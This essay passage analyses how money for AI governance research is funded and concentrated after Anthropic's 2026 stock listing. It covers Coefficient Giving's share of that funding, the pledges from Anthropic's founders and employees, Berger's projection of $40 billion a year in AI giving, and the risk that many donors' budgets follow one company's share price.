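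Governments have also added money. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, chose eight scientists who could each direct up to £50 million of research, some of it on AI. Several countries now have institutes that employ researchers to test AI models. Berger thinks philanthropy still has to build much of the expertise, because these institutes have found it hard to keep staff. Even so, the institutes give researchers an employer other than a foundation or an AI company.

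This evidence is not enough for a sound estimate of Coefficient's share of AI *governance* funding after 2023. Most of the figures cover AI safety as a whole, and large general grants often pay for both technical and policy work. Coefficient's share of governance funding could even rise while its share of AI safety funding falls. If Coefficient spent $200 million of its $1 billion on governance in 2026 and the other funders spent $50 million of their $793 million, it would supply 80% of governance funding but only 56% of the total. The $200 million and $50 million are invented, but Coefficient's real share of governance funding could easily be higher than its share of the total, since so many of the newer funders favour technical work.

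Funders' aims have diversified more clearly outside catastrophic risk than within it. The OpenAI Foundation's interests include AI's effects on the economy and on young people. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. In 2016, Karnofsky thought that subject could wait. Labour economists who would once have struggled to interest Open Philanthropy in job losses can now approach a rich funder, although that funder is an AI company.

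AI companies and their founders may prefer to fund research on some questions about jobs over others. Altman helped pay for a $60 million study of unconditional cash by OpenResearch, a laboratory he launched with a pledge of $10 million. About a third of its 3,000 participants received $1,000 a month for three years, and the rest received $50 a month. Observer reports that the cash gave people more freedom over work and housing but didn't solve problems such as chronic illness. The research is useful to a government that expects automation to eliminate jobs, but deciding whether to slow automation down would require a different study, which an AI company has less reason to pay for.

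### Anthropic's listing

Much larger sums may follow from Anthropic's stock market listing. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, and trading began the next day. The price opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026).

Anthropic and its staff have promised roughly 20% of the company to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that 5% of its shares would go to a new Public Benefit Fund, with up to another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set level. About half the employees have pledged shares through a donation programme, and Anthropic adds one to three shares for each one pledged. The seven founders have said they will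 give away 80% of their equity.

TechCrunch estimated that the promises would be worth $156 billion at a share price of about $95. That includes about $80 billion for the Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares, about $23 billion for the employees' pledges and about $53 billion for the company's matching shares. Canelakes calculates that the total falls to $144 billion at $87.64. Neither total includes the founders' pledge, worth another $112 billion at the original price of $83.

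Little of this money can reach researchers soon. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs. The founders' pledges are also "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, thinks few technology executives have given away nearly everything. But he expects these donors to act more urgently because of the peril and promise they see in AI.

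Any figure for the share that will go to AI governance would be a guess, because the founders haven't decided who will receive their money and Anthropic has set no timetable for its fund. Anthropic says it keeps its safety research inside the company because the work also has commercial value. The fund is for other things, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help with changes in the labour market. It won't use its shares for lobbying or political giving. That would still allow policy research, but the announcement doesn't mention any.

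### Forty billion dollars a year

*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports Berger's projection of about $40 billion a year for the whole wave of AI giving, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Berger was restating a calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public, the listings would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away about $37 billion, which Berger rounds up.

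The projection covers every cause, from malaria to farm animals. If 1% of it went to AI governance, the field would receive $400 million a year, as much as Coefficient's published grants for all AI safety in 2025. So even minor interest from these donors could transform the field.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who studies philanthropy, doubts the assumed spending rate. In a debate with Berger, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he said rich people's giving has tended to stay around 1% or 1.5% of their assets a year. At 1.5%, assets of $400 billion would produce $6 billion a year in giving. Reich is particularly worried about donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax benefit but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Berger replied that such funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich pointed out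 that many accounts may still pay out almost nothing.

Reich also gave a reason the estimate might be too low. Donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten or twenty years should want to spend before then. If they act on that belief, AI safety would be an obvious place to start, and Berger expects historically large increases there.

### Many donors enriched by one company

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so the listing could produce thousands of donors where the field once had a handful. Their priorities will differ. At least one founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children, and charities that work on extreme poverty or wild animals hope to attract other donors. If a proposal needs only one willing donor, a researcher is better off with hundreds of people to ask, even if most of them have worked at the same company.

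But few of these people will have time to read proposals. Reich argues that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, finish in their lifetimes, and avoid employing a large staff. He thinks they can usually manage only two of the three by themselves, and recommends handing the money to organisations such as Coefficient. That is sensible advice for each donor, but if many take it, the number of donors could grow by thousands while hardly anyone new decides what to fund.

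Berger expects new donors to defer to existing organisations like his "well under 50 percent" of the time, partly because about half the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which has its own staff. Berger runs Coefficient, which funds Asterisk, the magazine that hosted the debate, so both organisations have an interest in how this looks. His forecast also leaves room for Coefficient to have a great deal of influence. If it advised on a fifth of $40 billion a year, it would direct $8 billion, four times the $2 billion it was on track to give away in 2026. Its share of AI governance funding could be higher than its share of other funding, because it knows that field unusually well and, as Smith reports, Anthropic's executives favour it.

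Cameron Meyer Shorb, who heads the charity Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press in a report carried by KSL that he had connected with a couple of Anthropic employees, but that relationships with the advisers who help plan donors' giving were perhaps more important. An AI governance institute would probably reach the same conclusion.

Former colleagues may also share assumptions. Many people presumably joined Anthropic because they thought a careful company should build powerful AI before a careless one did. They could disagree about almost everything else and still be reluctant to fund a study of whether Anthropic should exist. A researcher could take that study to the OpenAI Foundation, which has less reason to protect a competitor. But neither they nor the foundation would be natural funders of a study of whether *any* company should be allowed to build such systems.

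### Budgets that follow a share price

A group with ten donors normally has some protection if one of them runs out of money. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that all ten stop in the same year is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If all ten would stop because of the same fall in Anthropic's share price, the chance of losing them all is 10%, the same as with one donor.

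Stan worried about this dependence. By TechCrunch's figures, a one-dollar change in the share price already changes the value of Anthropic's charitable promises by about $1.6 billion. If donors gave a tenth of the promised amount each year, a one-dollar fall would cut annual giving by about $160 million, as much as the maximum value of the grant to Resolution.

The money could also come at the wrong times. If one of Anthropic's systems caused a serious accident, governments and the public would want outside experts to investigate, but the company's share price would probably fall just as those experts needed more money. In a boom, institutes could expand quickly and then have to lay people off.

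A more troubling possibility is that donors would avoid funding research that might lower the share price. The financial motive is weak for most employees. If a critical report lowered the price by 1%, someone who had pledged $10 million in shares would have $100,000 less to give. The shares fell by 8.5% on their second day of trading without any such report. The founders have much more at stake, since their pledges average $16 billion each and a 1% fall would leave each with about $160 million less to give on average. Loyalty to colleagues may well influence both groups more than these sums do.

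This dependence needn't last. Once a donor sells shares and puts the cash in a charitable account, a later crash can't shrink it. An institute can also ask for several years' money in advance or keep a reserve. The Public Benefit Fund is more exposed, because its stake is meant to grow with the company. Anthropic also owns the fund outright, so even if its grant programme were well run, grantees who study Anthropic would depend on the company for money.

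The old concentration of funding has the advantage of depending less on Anthropic's share price. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and Observer puts Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion. If Anthropic's shares collapsed, Good Ventures could probably keep funding AI governance research, while many of the newer donors could not. A researcher with one grant from Good Ventures and one from an Anthropic employee may therefore have safer funding than a colleague with ten grants from Anthropic employees.
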